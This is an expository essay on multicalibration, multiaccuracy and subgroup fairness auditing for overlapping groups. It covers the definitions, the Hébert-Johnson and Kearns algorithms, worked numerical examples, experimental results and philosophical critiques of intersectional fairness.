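# Guaranteeing model behaviour across overlapping subgroups that nobody listed in advance

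## What a guarantee for overlapping groups promises

A multi-group guarantee is a statement about a machine-learning model that holds separately within each of many groups of people, however those groups overlap. Research on such guarantees grew out of work on algorithmic fairness in the late 2010s. People usually judge a model by its average error over everyone it serves, which can hide errors within particular groups. A model may be overconfident about users in one country, as Barlow and Titherington (2026) point out in *Beyond average*, or wrong about some segment that nobody thought to check. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) give the example of a model that estimates disease risk well for the general population but badly for patients with a certain medical history. These patients are so few that the errors barely change the average, but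 no doctor should rely on the model for them.

Such gaps occur in practice. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) cites an audit of three commercial face recognition systems that each identified gender correctly in roughly 90% of cases on a popular benchmark, but whose accuracy for dark-skinned women and light-skinned men differed by as much as 34 percentage points.

### A lender that gets the average right

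*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) begins with the example of a lender who wants to know how likely each applicant is to repay a mortgage. People in one community are poorer on average and less likely to repay. An algorithm built to raise the lender's returns may distinguish mainly between applicants elsewhere, where there is more to gain, and give everyone in this community the same low probability of repayment.

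That number can be exactly right as an average. In an extreme case, half the community would certainly repay, the other half certainly would not, and the algorithm gives everybody a probability of one half. Comparing the predictions with the community's repayment record would reveal no error, but the creditworthy half would still be refused loans, leaving the community even less represented among borrowers than before. The lender could have avoided this mistake if the application forms held enough information to identify the creditworthy half.

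### The definitions

Here x is all the information the model is given about a person, and y is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens (for example, the person repays) and 0 if it does not. A *predictor* is a function p that turns each x into a probability p(x) between 0 and 1. A *group* is a function g with g(x) = 1 for members and g(x) = 0 for everyone else. One person can belong to many groups. The *group family*, G, is the collection of groups that a guarantee covers, given either as a list or as a type of rule, such as every combination of four traits. The *group mass* is the share of the population that belongs to a group, written P[g(x) = 1], where P means probability. E means an average over the population, and a vertical bar inside the brackets means "among the cases where".

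A predictor has *calibration* if, among cases with predicted probability v, the outcome occurs in a fraction v:

E[ y | p(x) = v ] = v, for every value v that the predictor uses.

On the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. Real predictors miss this mark by some amount, and the *calibration error* measures the miss. It takes the gap between predicted and observed rates at each value v, weights the gap by how often the predictor uses that value, and adds up the results:

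calibration error = sum over v of P[ p(x) = v ] · | E[ y | p(x) = v ] − v |

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain on half of all days and a 20% chance on the other half. If it rains on 50% of the former and 20% of the latter, the calibration error is 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.5| + 0.5 × |0.2 − 0.2| = 0.05. The lender who gives everyone in the community the same number has a calibration error of zero, so calibration on large groups is too weak a condition.

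There are two ways to ask for more. *Multiaccuracy* requires that the average prediction match the average outcome within every group in the family, up to a small tolerance α:

| E[ p(x) − y | g(x) = 1 ] | ≤ α, for every g in G.

If the family contains the creditworthy half of the community, the lender fails multiaccuracy, because the average prediction in that group is one half and everyone in it repays. But multiaccuracy still lets errors cancel within a group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a group in which each person has a true chance of exactly one half, and a predictor that gives half of them probability 1 and the rest probability 0. The average prediction matches the true average, even though people with the same chance get different predictions.

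*Multicalibration* closes that gap by requiring calibration within every group in the family at once:

| E[ y | g(x) = 1, p(x) = v ] − v | ≤ α, for every g in G and every value v.

Multicalibration requires that, among the members of any group in the family who received the prediction v, about a fraction v have the outcome. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow exceptions for up to a fraction α of each group, since some predictions will go to too few people to check. To reach multicalibration, their algorithm searches for a group and a prediction value where the predicted and actual rates differ, corrects the predictions there and searches again.

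Later work often folds all of this into one number. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) defines the multicalibration error as the worst group's total:

multicalibration error = maximum over g in G of the sum over v of P[ g(x) = 1 and p(x) = v ] · | E[ y | g(x) = 1, p(x) = v ] − v |

Within one group, the weights add up to the group's share of the population, so a group with 1% of the population can contribute at most 0.01 to the error, even if every prediction about its members is as wrong as possible. An error of 0.01 therefore places no limit on how wrong the predictions for that group can be. For a group with 10% of the population, the same error limits the average gap among its members to 0.1. Anyone reading a multicalibration result needs to know the size of the smallest group they care about.

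### Why the guarantee cannot cover every subset

Each new way of dividing people up can expose an error that earlier divisions missed. The philosopher Lily Hu (2024) illustrates this with a hypothetical risk score in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*. The table covers people who all received a score of 8, meaning an 80% risk, and gives the share of each group who had the outcome. All eight groups are the same size.

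| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |

The score is calibrated by race, by age, and by the two combined, but it is badly miscalibrated by sex. The outcome occurs in 92.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women.

No realistic model can be calibrated for every possible subset of people. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) observe that any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it got wrong, and somebody can always define that group after the fact. The same problem applies to calibration. The subsets also include every group of one, and to be calibrated on a single person, a predictor has to give that person's true probability.

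Data cannot reveal a person's true probability of defaulting on a given loan, because that person repays it or defaults only once. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) compares two imaginary worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God picked half the days at random before the start of time and made rain certain on those and impossible on the rest. A forecaster who sees only dates and whether it rained cannot tell the two worlds apart, yet the true probability of rain differs between them on every day. Pooling similar people does not solve the problem, because everyone belongs to many pools. An insurer can estimate Alice's risk of death from women of her age, from people with her blood pressure or from people in her job, and will generally get different answers. If the insurer counts only people who match Alice on everything,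 too few remain to estimate her risk.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose a compromise in which the guarantee covers every *identifiable group*, meaning any set of people that a simple computation on the available data could have picked out before the outcomes were known. Suppose an auditor later finds a set of people who did better than the model predicted. Either the learning algorithm overlooked their promise or they were lucky. The guarantee covers them if a simple computation could have picked them out beforehand. Whoever chooses the family of computations decides what counts as simple, for instance combinations of four attributes or decision trees of limited depth. A random set of people isn't covered, because the only way to describe it is to list its members.

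This is less restrictive than it may sound, since with fifty yes/no attributes there are about 3.7 million ways to pick four and specify an answer to each. But the value of the guarantee depends on the choice of family. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each person has k yes/no traits, all combinations are equally common, and the outcome is 1 exactly when the number of "yes" answers is odd. A predictor that gives everyone one half is then perfectly multicalibrated for every group defined by fewer than k traits, even though all k traits together determine the outcome.

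Hu's own conclusion is more critical. Many authors defend calibration within groups by saying that a score then "means the same thing" for everyone who receives it. But a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8 in the table has a risk of 80% if we think of her as white, 67.5% as a woman and 70% as a 20-year-old white woman, and calibration does not determine which to use. On Hu's view, multicalibration adds more groups without settling that question. This seems right, so nobody should claim that multicalibration certifies any one person's number, because it is a guarantee about averages over groups, many of them quite narrow.

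### Groups without protected traits

These definitions don't mention race, sex or any other legally protected trait. A group is any set of people that a rule in the family can pick out, so the creditworthy half of the lender's community might be people with long tenancies and steady pay. This is a legal advantage in places that forbid special treatment based on sensitive traits.

The guarantee can also help people whose demographic group is not recorded in the data. Kim and colleagues took models for gender detection in photographs, medical diagnosis and income prediction, and corrected them with a method that looks for identifiable groups with systematic errors. The method was not given minority status, but accuracy still rose for minority groups in all three cases because other features correlated with that status.

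Without such features, the guarantee does not protect the creditworthy members of a community. If the lender knows only which community applicants live in, no rule can separate those members from the rest, and predicting the community average for everyone is multicalibrated. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, add that a decision-maker who wants to discriminate could cause this deliberately by deleting the features that would define the group. The choice of features and of the family of groups therefore needs scrutiny separate from any proof about the model.

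### Equal rates, truthful probabilities, best achievable results

Researchers have proposed three different guarantees for groups. One is *equal rates*, meaning that some statistic of the model's decisions should be about the same in every group. The statistic might be the share of applicants who get a loan, or the false positive rate, which is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags. Kearns and colleagues work with guarantees of this kind. Another is *truthful probabilities*, which multicalibration offers.

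These two can conflict. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten winter days and city B a 20% chance. It rains on eight of the days in A and two in B, so the forecasts are calibrated in both cities. But a tourist who stays away whenever the chance of rain is above 50% misses every dry day in A and none in B. The mayor of A complains that the forecast gave her city's dry days a much higher chance of rain than B's, though they were just as sunny. To satisfy her, the forecaster would have to give both cities the same average forecast and be wrong about at least one of them.

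The complaint looks weak here because nobody could have told the dry days from the wet ones in advance. It is stronger where past injustice shaped the data. If a community's wages are low because of historical discrimination, a truthful estimate of repayment carries that history into the next round of loans, and a society may deliberately decide to depart from that estimate. But Rothblum and Yona warn that as the group family grows, the only way to equalise rates may be to make trivial predictions, or to predict less accurately for some groups so that they match the others.

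Their own paper is about the remaining promise, a result *close to the best achievable for that group*. Fix a benchmark class H of candidate rules and a loss function L that scores mistakes, and write L_g(h) for the loss of rule h on group g. The promise is

L_g(h) ≤ ( minimum over h′ in H of L_g(h′) ) + ε, for every g in G,

where ε is again a small tolerance. Suppose one rule suits a large group and a different rule suits a small one. Ordinary training will tend to settle on the large group's rule, since that keeps the average loss low. The promise forbids this, because a much better rule for the small group exists. If no one belongs to both groups, the fix is easy: use each group's own best rule. A person who belongs to both can still receive only one prediction, and that is where the difficulty lies. The promise is also relative to H. If every rule in H is bad for a group, a bad result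 satisfies it.

### From a truthful prediction to a served need

In the sense relevant to these guarantees, aligning an AI system means making its behaviour serve what its users want and need. A truthful probability can help with that. Gopalan and Hu use the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, where carrying it on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without it is a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is v, the average loss is 0.1 × (1 − v) from taking the umbrella and 0.9 × v from leaving it, so it is worth taking whenever v is at least 0.1. If the forecast is calibrated, this is the best rule for someone who knows only the forecast.

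Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but a user whose rule is to carry an umbrella at a 30% chance of rain will carry one every day. Multicalibration reduces this problem by making the forecast vary with any differences the group family can detect. The user must still decide how bad getting wet is compared with carrying an umbrella, and someone with a good raincoat would want a different rule.

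The gap is wider when a system writes answers, as a chatbot does. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes two equally common types of user and two possible responses, where each type gets full value from a different response and nothing from the other. The prediction that half of all users prefer the first response is correct, but a system that acts on it by giving everyone the same response, or the same random mix of the two, delivers only half the value that it could if it knew each user's type.

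Brodkey and colleagues therefore judge a system by its users' welfare, meaning the average value they get from its responses, and compare each group's welfare with the best that any fixed mix of responses could give that group. This is the best-achievable promise with welfare in place of prediction loss. Welfare is harder to observe than repayment or rain. Developers usually learn what users want by asking them which of two responses is better, and a user who slightly prefers the first can give the same answer as one who finds the second useless.

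## Auditing a classifier for groups defined by combinations of traits

The best-known early work on equal rates for overlapping groups is the 2018 paper on fairness gerrymandering. Kearns and colleagues begin it with a toy example. Half of a population is black and half white, half of each race is male, and a classifier accepts black men and white women and rejects everyone else. These are its acceptance rates:

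| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier that rejects every black woman and every white man can still have equal rejection rates for men and women, and for black and white people. The paper calls this pattern "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, but a training method that equalises rates only by sex and by race can produce it by accident.

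An auditor can list every combination of two traits, but 30 yes/no traits have more than a billion combinations, so Kearns and colleagues define the groups by a type of rule instead of listing them. Facebook's hate speech policy, as ProPublica described it in 2017, similarly covered any group defined by combining protected traits such as race, sex and religion, so black women counted as a group in their own right.

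### Subgroup fairness

Let D be the classifier's decision about a person, with D = 1 if it accepts them. The groups depend only on *protected attributes*, meaning traits such as race or age that somebody has decided to guard, while the classifier may use other information as well. Subgroup fairness for acceptance rates requires

P[ g(x) = 1 ] · | P[ D = 1 | g(x) = 1 ] − P[ D = 1 ] | ≤ γ, for every g in G,

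where γ is a small tolerance. The left-hand side is the group's violation: its mass times the gap between its acceptance rate and everyone's. Black women in the table have a mass of 0.25 and a gap of 0.5, so their violation is 0.125. For women as a whole it is zero.

The version for false positive rates looks only at people without the outcome:

The audit compares the classifier's false positive rate within each group g in a collection G to its false positive rate over the whole population. Here g(x) = 1 means that a person with traits x belongs to the group, D = 1 means that the classifier predicts positive, and y = 0 means that the true label is negative. The audit multiplies the absolute difference between the two rates by the fraction of the population that belongs to the group and has a negative label. The classifier passes if this product is at most γ for every group:

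P[ g(x) = 1 and y = 0 ] · | P[ D = 1 | g(x) = 1, y = 0 ] − P[ D = 1 | y = 0 ] | ≤ γ, for every g in G.

The gap is multiplied by the group's mass, its share of the population, because an auditor can't measure the gap precisely in a small group. Suppose an auditor has 2,000 records and a group makes up 1% of them. Among those 20 people, chance alone will typically move the acceptance rate by about 11 percentage points. Multiplying by 0.01 shrinks that uncertainty to about 0.1 percentage points. With this weighting, the auditor can measure violations for all the groups at once, and the data needed grows roughly with the number of traits rather than the number of groups.

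This protects small groups less, as the multicalibration error does, because any gap counts for little if the group is small enough. Foulds (2019) complained in a set of slides that subgroup fairness "punts on small groups" so that it can be proved to carry over to new data.

### Why auditing is a learning problem

An auditor in this setting sees each person's protected attributes, the decision and the outcome. The auditor does not need to know what else went into the decision, such as consumer data that a credit-scoring company bought. Checking one group takes simple counting, but finding the worst group among a billion is difficult.

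Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to a standard problem in machine learning. For example, an auditor could guess the decisions of the classifier in the table from race and sex, using the rule "accepted if a black man, otherwise rejected". The rule is right for 75% of the population, everyone except white women, whereas coin-flipping would be right half the time. In general, when a classifier accepts half of all people, a group with violation v gives a rule that guesses the decisions correctly with probability 1/2 + 2v. (If the group's acceptance rate is too low, the rule guesses rejection for members and acceptance for everyone else.) Conversely, any rule in the family that beats guessing reveals a group with unequal treatment. For false positive rates, the auditor does the same using only people without the outcome.

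Agnostic learning means finding the rule in a family that best matches a set of labels, without assuming that any rule matches them well. Auditing needs only the weak form, which also determines how much computation multicalibration requires. But under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm for the weak form succeeds on every population, even if the groups are just combinations of yes/no traits.

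But this is a worst-case result, and machine learning routinely succeeds on problems that are intractable in the worst case. The equivalence holds for each dataset separately, so if logistic regression can find good rules on a dataset, it can also find the unfairly treated groups there. Researchers have also looked for kinds of data on which auditing is provably fast. *Polynomial time auditing of statistical subgroup fairness for Gaussian data* covers data that follow a bell curve.

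An audit can prove unfairness much more easily than fairness. If it finds a group that the classifier treats unfairly, anyone can check the finding by counting. If it finds no such group, either none exists or the search missed one.

### The game between a learner and an auditor

Kearns and colleagues also want to train a classifier that passes the audit, with as little error as possible. Some solution always exists, because a classifier that accepts everyone treats all groups alike, however useless it is. To find a better one, they set up a game between two algorithms. The *learner* chooses a classifier h. The *auditor* chooses a group g and a penalty λ between 0 and some cap C. The score is

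error of h + λ · ( violation for g − γ ).

The learner tries to minimize the score and the auditor tries to maximize it. If any group's violation exceeds γ, the auditor's best move is to apply the full penalty C to the group with the largest violation. Otherwise, its best move is to apply no penalty. Once neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the learner's error is the lowest that the fairness constraints allow, and no group's violation exceeds γ by more than about 1/C.

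The version that they ran on real data goes as follows.

1. The learner starts with some classifier, and there are no penalties.
2. The auditor looks at the average behaviour of all the learner's classifiers so far and searches for the group with the largest violation. If it is above γ, the auditor charges C for that group in this round.
3. The learner averages the penalties from all rounds so far and trains a new classifier to minimise error plus penalties.
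4. The two repeat steps 2 and 3, usually thousands of times. The result is the whole collection of classifiers, and each decision comes from one of them picked at random.

Step 3 is ordinary training with different weights on mistakes. Suppose a group contains a fifth of the people without the outcome, its false positive rate is too high, and the average penalty on it is 5. Wrongly flagging a member now counts five times as much as an ordinary mistake. Wrongly flagging anybody else counts for nothing, because it raises the overall false positive rate and so narrows the gap between that rate and the group's. The next classifier may well overshoot and flag too many people outside the group, in which case the auditor will penalise a different group. Averaging over rounds gradually damps these swings.

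Because of the random pick in step 4, two applicants with identical files can get different decisions. This is awkward for a method meant to produce fair treatment, and a lender might find it hard to explain to the rejected applicant.

A second version of the game adds random noise to the learner's choices and provably finishes in a polynomial number of rounds, but that number can be large. For 2,000 records, an accuracy parameter of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 100 million rounds, each of which requires training many classifiers. The simpler version, known as fictitious play, is only guaranteed to converge eventually, but it needs just one new classifier and one audit per round.

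### What happened on real data

The 2018 experiment used the public Communities and Crime dataset, which has 1,994 records and 122 features from census, police and FBI sources. Each record describes a US community rather than a person, and the task was to predict whether its rate of violent crime was in the top 30%. A false positive is a lower-crime community that the classifier labels high-crime. Kearns and colleagues treated 18 attributes related to race as protected, including the racial makeup of residents and police and the average income of each racial group. Each group consisted of the communities for which some weighted sum of these 18 numbers exceeded a threshold.

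Always answering "lower crime" gives an error of 0.30. Most runs had roughly settled by 8,000 rounds. Together, the runs gave options ranging from an error of 0.21 with no violation that the auditor could find to an error of 0.12 with a violation of 0.025. Choosing among these options is a policy question.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) then tested the method on four datasets in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*. They again used weighted sums to define the groups and targeted false positive rates. The last column shows the error from always guessing the more common outcome.

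| Dataset | Records | Prediction | Protected attributes | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | High violent crime | 18, on race | 0.30 |
| Law School | 2,053 | Passing the bar exam | 4, on race, income, age and gender | 0.49 |
| Student | 396 | Course performance | 5, on age, gender, relationships and alcohol use | 0.47 |
| Adult | 2,021 | Income of at least $50,000 | 3, on age, race and gender | 0.50 |

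On the Communities and Crime data, they cut the largest violation from 0.026 to under 0.005, while the error rose from 0.12 to 0.16. For a group whose lower-crime members make up 10% of all communities, this is equivalent to cutting the gap in the false positive rate from 26 points to less than 5. On the Student data, they removed all the unfairness that the auditor could find while adding about 2 points of error.

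They also tested whether equalising rates for each attribute separately is enough in practice to avoid cases like the toy example. They trained models with an existing method that does this, then audited the results for combinations of attributes. The simpler method did nearly as well on Law School but left clearly larger violations on the other three datasets, so the problem does arise by accident. The number of protected attributes does not predict where it arises, since Adult has even fewer than Law School.

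The auditor in these experiments was a linear regression, which could have missed the worst groups. To check, Kearns and colleagues ran a brute-force audit on Communities and Crime with only two protected attributes, the white and black shares of the population, and 400 groups. At the start, 61% of the groups had violations above 0.02, and the classifier wrongly labelled communities that were mostly white as high-crime more often than average. By round 7 the bias was against mostly black communities instead, and by round 13 it was against mostly white ones again. After about 1,300 rounds no group had a violation above 0.0028.

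This is good evidence that the auditor works with two attributes, but weaker evidence that it works with 18. On Adult, the algorithm had not settled after 180,000 rounds. The penalty cap was 10, and in theory a cap that low lets groups exceed the tolerance by about 0.1, which is several times the violations at issue. The support for these classifiers therefore comes from measurement, not from the theorem. All the measurements used the same records as the training, so they don't show whether the classifiers would treat new people equally, which is a real worry for the data on 396 students.

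### Equal error rates against accurate prediction

Even if all of this worked perfectly, equal rates might still be the wrong goal, as the rain forecasts for two cities suggest. If any forecast above 50% counts as a rain warning, the false positive rate is 100% in A and 0% in B, which is a violation of 0.08 for each city. Yet the decision whether to warn is right on 16 days out of 20. A forecaster who knows only which city it is has to warn equally often in both to equalise the false positive rates, and would then expect to be right half the time.

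Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give a medical example. Tay-Sachs disease is rare in general but much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. A genomics company that equalised error rates might have to understate the risk for Ashkenazi customers, which would help nobody. It should instead look for what distinguishes high-risk from low-risk people within each population, even if the false positive rate stays higher among Ashkenazi customers.

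One answer to the objection that equal rates conflict with the true probabilities is "yes, and purposely so!" This argument is serious in decisions about loans and jobs, where past discrimination has shaped the data, but it does not apply to Tay-Sachs.

But if the aim is to correct injustice, it is not clear why the rates should be equal. *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (Kong, 2022) considers a philosophy department that uses an algorithm to choose graduate students. In a 2018 survey, Black people made up 1.1% of US philosophy PhDs and 13.4% of the population. If 30 white men and 3 Black women apply, an equal admission rate of one third admits ten white men and one Black woman, and the field stays as it was. Kong argues that fairness may require admitting two or all three of the Black women. The corrective argument therefore supports rates that depend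 on each group's history, whereas subgroup fairness pulls every group in the family towards the same rate, whether or not it has suffered injustice.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues mention that a correction could be applied to a predictor that is already multicalibrated. That seems better, because it leaves the estimates truthful and makes any departure from them a visible decision that people can argue about. Another option is to give up on equality and ask for good predictions in each group, which *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (2019) suggests is what many groups actually want. But if "good" means a low average of the false positive and false negative rates, it can be impossible to satisfy all the overlapping groups at once.

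### Which groups count

Kong's larger complaint is that computer scientists, in defining these groups, have reduced intersectionality to sorting people into finer categories. The term comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw and describes how racism, sexism and other forms of oppression combine in people's lives. Crenshaw studied women of colour who were trying to leave violent partners while also facing poverty, biased employers and a lack of translated information. Sorting these women into finer categories would not have helped them.

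Kong also argues that the exercise cannot succeed on its own terms. Suppose that, in a company's past data, Asian men who hold work visas and attended East Coast universities fare better than Asian men who are citizens and attended West Coast universities. It is unclear whether the second group needs protection or the difference is a coincidence. If every combination counts, the groups shrink until most contain one person or nobody. If only large, computable groups count, whoever sets the cutoff excludes people who are scarce in the data because of oppression, which Kong considers fairness gerrymandering again.

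An auditor can handle a billion groups by searching for the worst one without listing them all. The main problem is small groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) treats this problem as both statistical and moral, and sketches a solution based on simple hypothesis tests, which check whether a gap is larger than chance would explain. In a group of 20 people, an acceptance rate 20 points below average would not quite be significant by the usual standard. Passing the model whenever a test finds nothing therefore gives the smallest groups the least protection, but no model would ever pass if it had to be proved fair to each of them. Statistics cannot settle who should bear the burden of proof, so someone has to make that moral choice.

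The best reply to Kong is that any workable standard has to leave some groups out, since every imperfect classifier would fail a rule that protected every set of people, and the rule would be no help in choosing between them. Limits on size and computability are at least public, and they are set before anyone knows which groups they will exclude. The size limit also need not shut out a small minority, because a group's size is measured as a share of the population under study, and an auditor can collect more records from that minority to make it a large part of the sample. Nor does the mathematics determine which attributes are protected. If relevance is a political question, as Kong says, then the attributes can be chosen politically, and the audit can reveal mistreatment that people had not thought to look for.

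I find this reply convincing for traits that appear in the data, but it does not cover traits that nobody recorded. Kong describes the experience of Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary researcher, with airport body scanners. The operator must press "male" or "female", and the scanner compares the traveller's body with a typical one of that sex. Costanza-Chock's body differs from both, so either button leads to an alarm and a search. An auditor could equalise false alarm rates across every combination of sex and race in the scanner's records without detecting this problem, because the records list nobody as nonbinary. Collecting more records would not help unless somebody first changed the questions on the form.

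## Multicalibration: the 2018 algorithm and its computing cost

Subgroup fairness asks a classifier to treat groups alike, whereas multicalibration asks a predictor to be right about each of them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who circulated their paper in 2017 and presented it at a conference in 2018, gave an algorithm that achieves this for any family of groups that are not too small. It works on one *patch* at a time, meaning the members of one group who currently receive about the same prediction:

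1. Give everybody a prediction of 0.5, or start from the predictions of an existing model. Divide the scale from 0 to 1 into narrow bins of equal width.
2. For each group in the family and each bin, take the members whose predictions fall in the bin. Skip them if they are a tiny part of the group.
3. Compare their average prediction with the share of them who have the outcome. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to all their predictions, cutting off anything below 0 or above 1.
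4. Go through the groups and bins again until a full pass changes nothing. Then give everybody in a bin that bin's average prediction.

The bins keep the patches from becoming too small to measure. Aaron Roth explains in the draft textbook *Uncertain* that without bins, each correction can create a new prediction value, so later corrections apply to ever smaller slices of the population and progress slows. The exceptions that the definition allows come from the skipping in step 2. With 20 bins and a tolerance of 0.05, the algorithm skips any patch that holds less than 0.25% of its group, so the skipped patches together never hold more than 5% of the group.

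### A worked example

Suppose the family consists of two overlapping groups, A and B, which divide the population into four cells. The squared error is the squared difference between the prediction and the true rate, averaged over the population. At the start, the predictions are off by 0.3 in two cells, each containing 20% of the population, and correct in the other two, so the squared error is 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.036.

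| Cell | Mass | True rate | Start | After 1st correction | After 2nd | After 3rd | After 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| B only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Squared error | | | 0.036 | 0.027 | 0.009 | 0.0045 | 0 |

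The algorithm starts with group A, where the true rate averages 0.65, and moves everyone in A to that value. This improves the predictions for people only in A, but the predictions for the overlap, which were exactly right, are now 0.15 too high. Members of B now have two different predictions, so the algorithm treats them as two patches and corrects each separately. It moves those at 0.5, who are only in B, to 0.2, and those at 0.65, who are also in A, back to 0.5. This leaves only the members of A who are not in B at 0.65, and the last correction moves them to 0.8.

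The first correction made the predictions worse for people in both A and B, but it also left those people as the only members of B with a prediction of 0.65. This made the group possible to find even though the family does not contain it.

This won't always happen. Suppose the true rates were 0.8 for people only in A, 0.8 for people only in B and 0.2 for people in both. Each group would average 0.5, so the starting predictions would already be multicalibrated for A and B, and the algorithm would stop immediately with its predictions for these three cells wrong by 0.3. The algorithm guarantees protection for the overlap only if somebody adds it to the family. Leaving a group out can even do harm. If the family in the original example contained only A, the algorithm would stop after the first correction and leave the overlap worse off than at the start.

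### Why the corrections come to an end

Since one correction can undo part of another, it isn't obvious that the process ever finishes. The proof that it does depends on a short calculation. Take a patch where everyone has the prediction v, and let r be the average true rate in the patch. Then

average of (true rate − v)² = average of (true rate − r)² + (r − v)².

Changing the prediction from v to r removes the last term and leaves the other alone, so

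fall in squared error = mass of the patch × (r − v)².

In the third correction above, for example, the mass is 0.2 and the gap is 0.15, so the squared error falls by 0.2 × 0.0225 = 0.0045. The first correction raised the overlap's share of the squared error from 0 to 0.0045, but it cut the share of the people only in A from 0.018 to 0.0045, so the total still fell. Each correction lowers the total however the groups overlap. The algorithm only corrects patches that have at least a minimum size and a minimum gap, so each correction reduces the squared error by at least a fixed amount. Since the squared error cannot go below zero, the algorithm must stop after a finite number of corrections.

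Nobody can observe true rates, but the same formula holds if we compare predictions with outcomes, which are 0 or 1. A developer can therefore measure progress from the data.

With real data the algorithm has to estimate r, so its gains are a little smaller. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that if the estimate is off by no more than a quarter of the tolerance α, each correction still lowers the squared error by at least α²/16 times the patch's mass. For a final tolerance of 0.1 and groups that each make up at least 10% of the population, their worst-case limit is 6.4 million corrections. Roth's version always picks the patch with the largest gain and measures error within groups somewhat differently. Its worst-case limit for a comparable guarantee is about 4 million corrections, though the example needed only four.

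Multiaccuracy, which only requires the average prediction in each group to be right, needs a simpler loop that shifts a whole group's predictions at once. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan had found this loop in 2009 for a problem in complexity theory. If we ignore the cutoffs at 0 and 1, the shifts add up, so their order does not matter. Roth points out that an ordinary least-squares regression on group membership can therefore find them all in one step. In the four-cell example, the regression would add 0.3 for membership of A and subtract 0.3 for membership of B, which gives the right prediction in every cell.

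That works because the two effects happen to cancel in the overlap. If the true rate there were 0.7, the regression would predict about 0.87 for people only in A, 0.27 for people only in B and 0.63 for people in both. Each group's average would be right, but all three cells would be off by about 7 percentage points. The multicalibration algorithm would still get every cell right in four corrections.

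### Size, running time and accuracy

The finished predictor is a list of instructions of the form "if this person is in group g and the current prediction is in bin v, add this amount". Its size is therefore roughly the number of corrections times the cost of checking whether someone belongs to a group. Let s be that cost, measured as the size of a logical circuit, and let μ be the mass of the smallest group in the family. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor of size

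O( s / (α⁴ μ) )

always exists, where O(...) means "at most a constant times". The number of groups does not appear in the formula, and neither does the complexity of the true rates. A guarantee for millions of groups need not produce a larger model than a guarantee for ten.

The algorithm checks every group on every pass, so its running time is proportional to the number of groups times a polynomial in 1/α and 1/μ.

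Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that, for any collection of benchmark predictors, such as a single neural network or all small decision trees, there is a multicalibrated predictor whose squared error is at most 6α higher than that of the best benchmark. In the proof, they group people by each benchmark's prediction (about 10%, about 20%, and so on) and add these groups to the family. A predictor that is calibrated within each of these groups corrects each benchmark's systematic errors.

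With α = 0.05, the 6α bound allows the squared error to rise by 0.3, but a predictor that gives everybody 0.5 never has a squared error above 0.25. The theorem is therefore informative only for much smaller values of α, and those make the bounds on size and running time very large.

A lemma behind the theorem is more useful in practice. With bins of width λ,

squared error of the benchmark − squared error of the new predictor ≥ average squared change in the predictions − (4α + λ).

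If α and λ are both 0.01 and the corrections move predictions by 0.3 for everyone, the average squared change is 0.09, so the squared error must fall by at least 0.04. Large corrections made for fairness therefore always improve accuracy for the population as a whole. This is an advantage over requiring equal error rates, which made the classifier for the crime data less accurate. The theorem does not guarantee that predictions will improve for every group outside the family, as the spoiled overlap shows.

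### Searching for a patch without listing the groups

A computer can check every group defined by four of fifty yes/no attributes. Using ten attributes gives about 10 trillion groups, too many for any computer to go through repeatedly. At that scale, multicalibration is practical only if an algorithm can find a miscalibrated group without checking each one in turn.

A *weak agnostic learner* can do this. A rule c represents a group, with c(x) = 1 for members and c(x) = −1 for everyone else. Each person has a label z between −1 and 1, and the correlation between the rule and the labels is E[ c(x) · z ]. The learner has two thresholds, ρ and a smaller τ. Whenever some rule in the family has a correlation of at least ρ with the labels, the learner returns a rule h, not necessarily from the family, whose correlation is at least τ.

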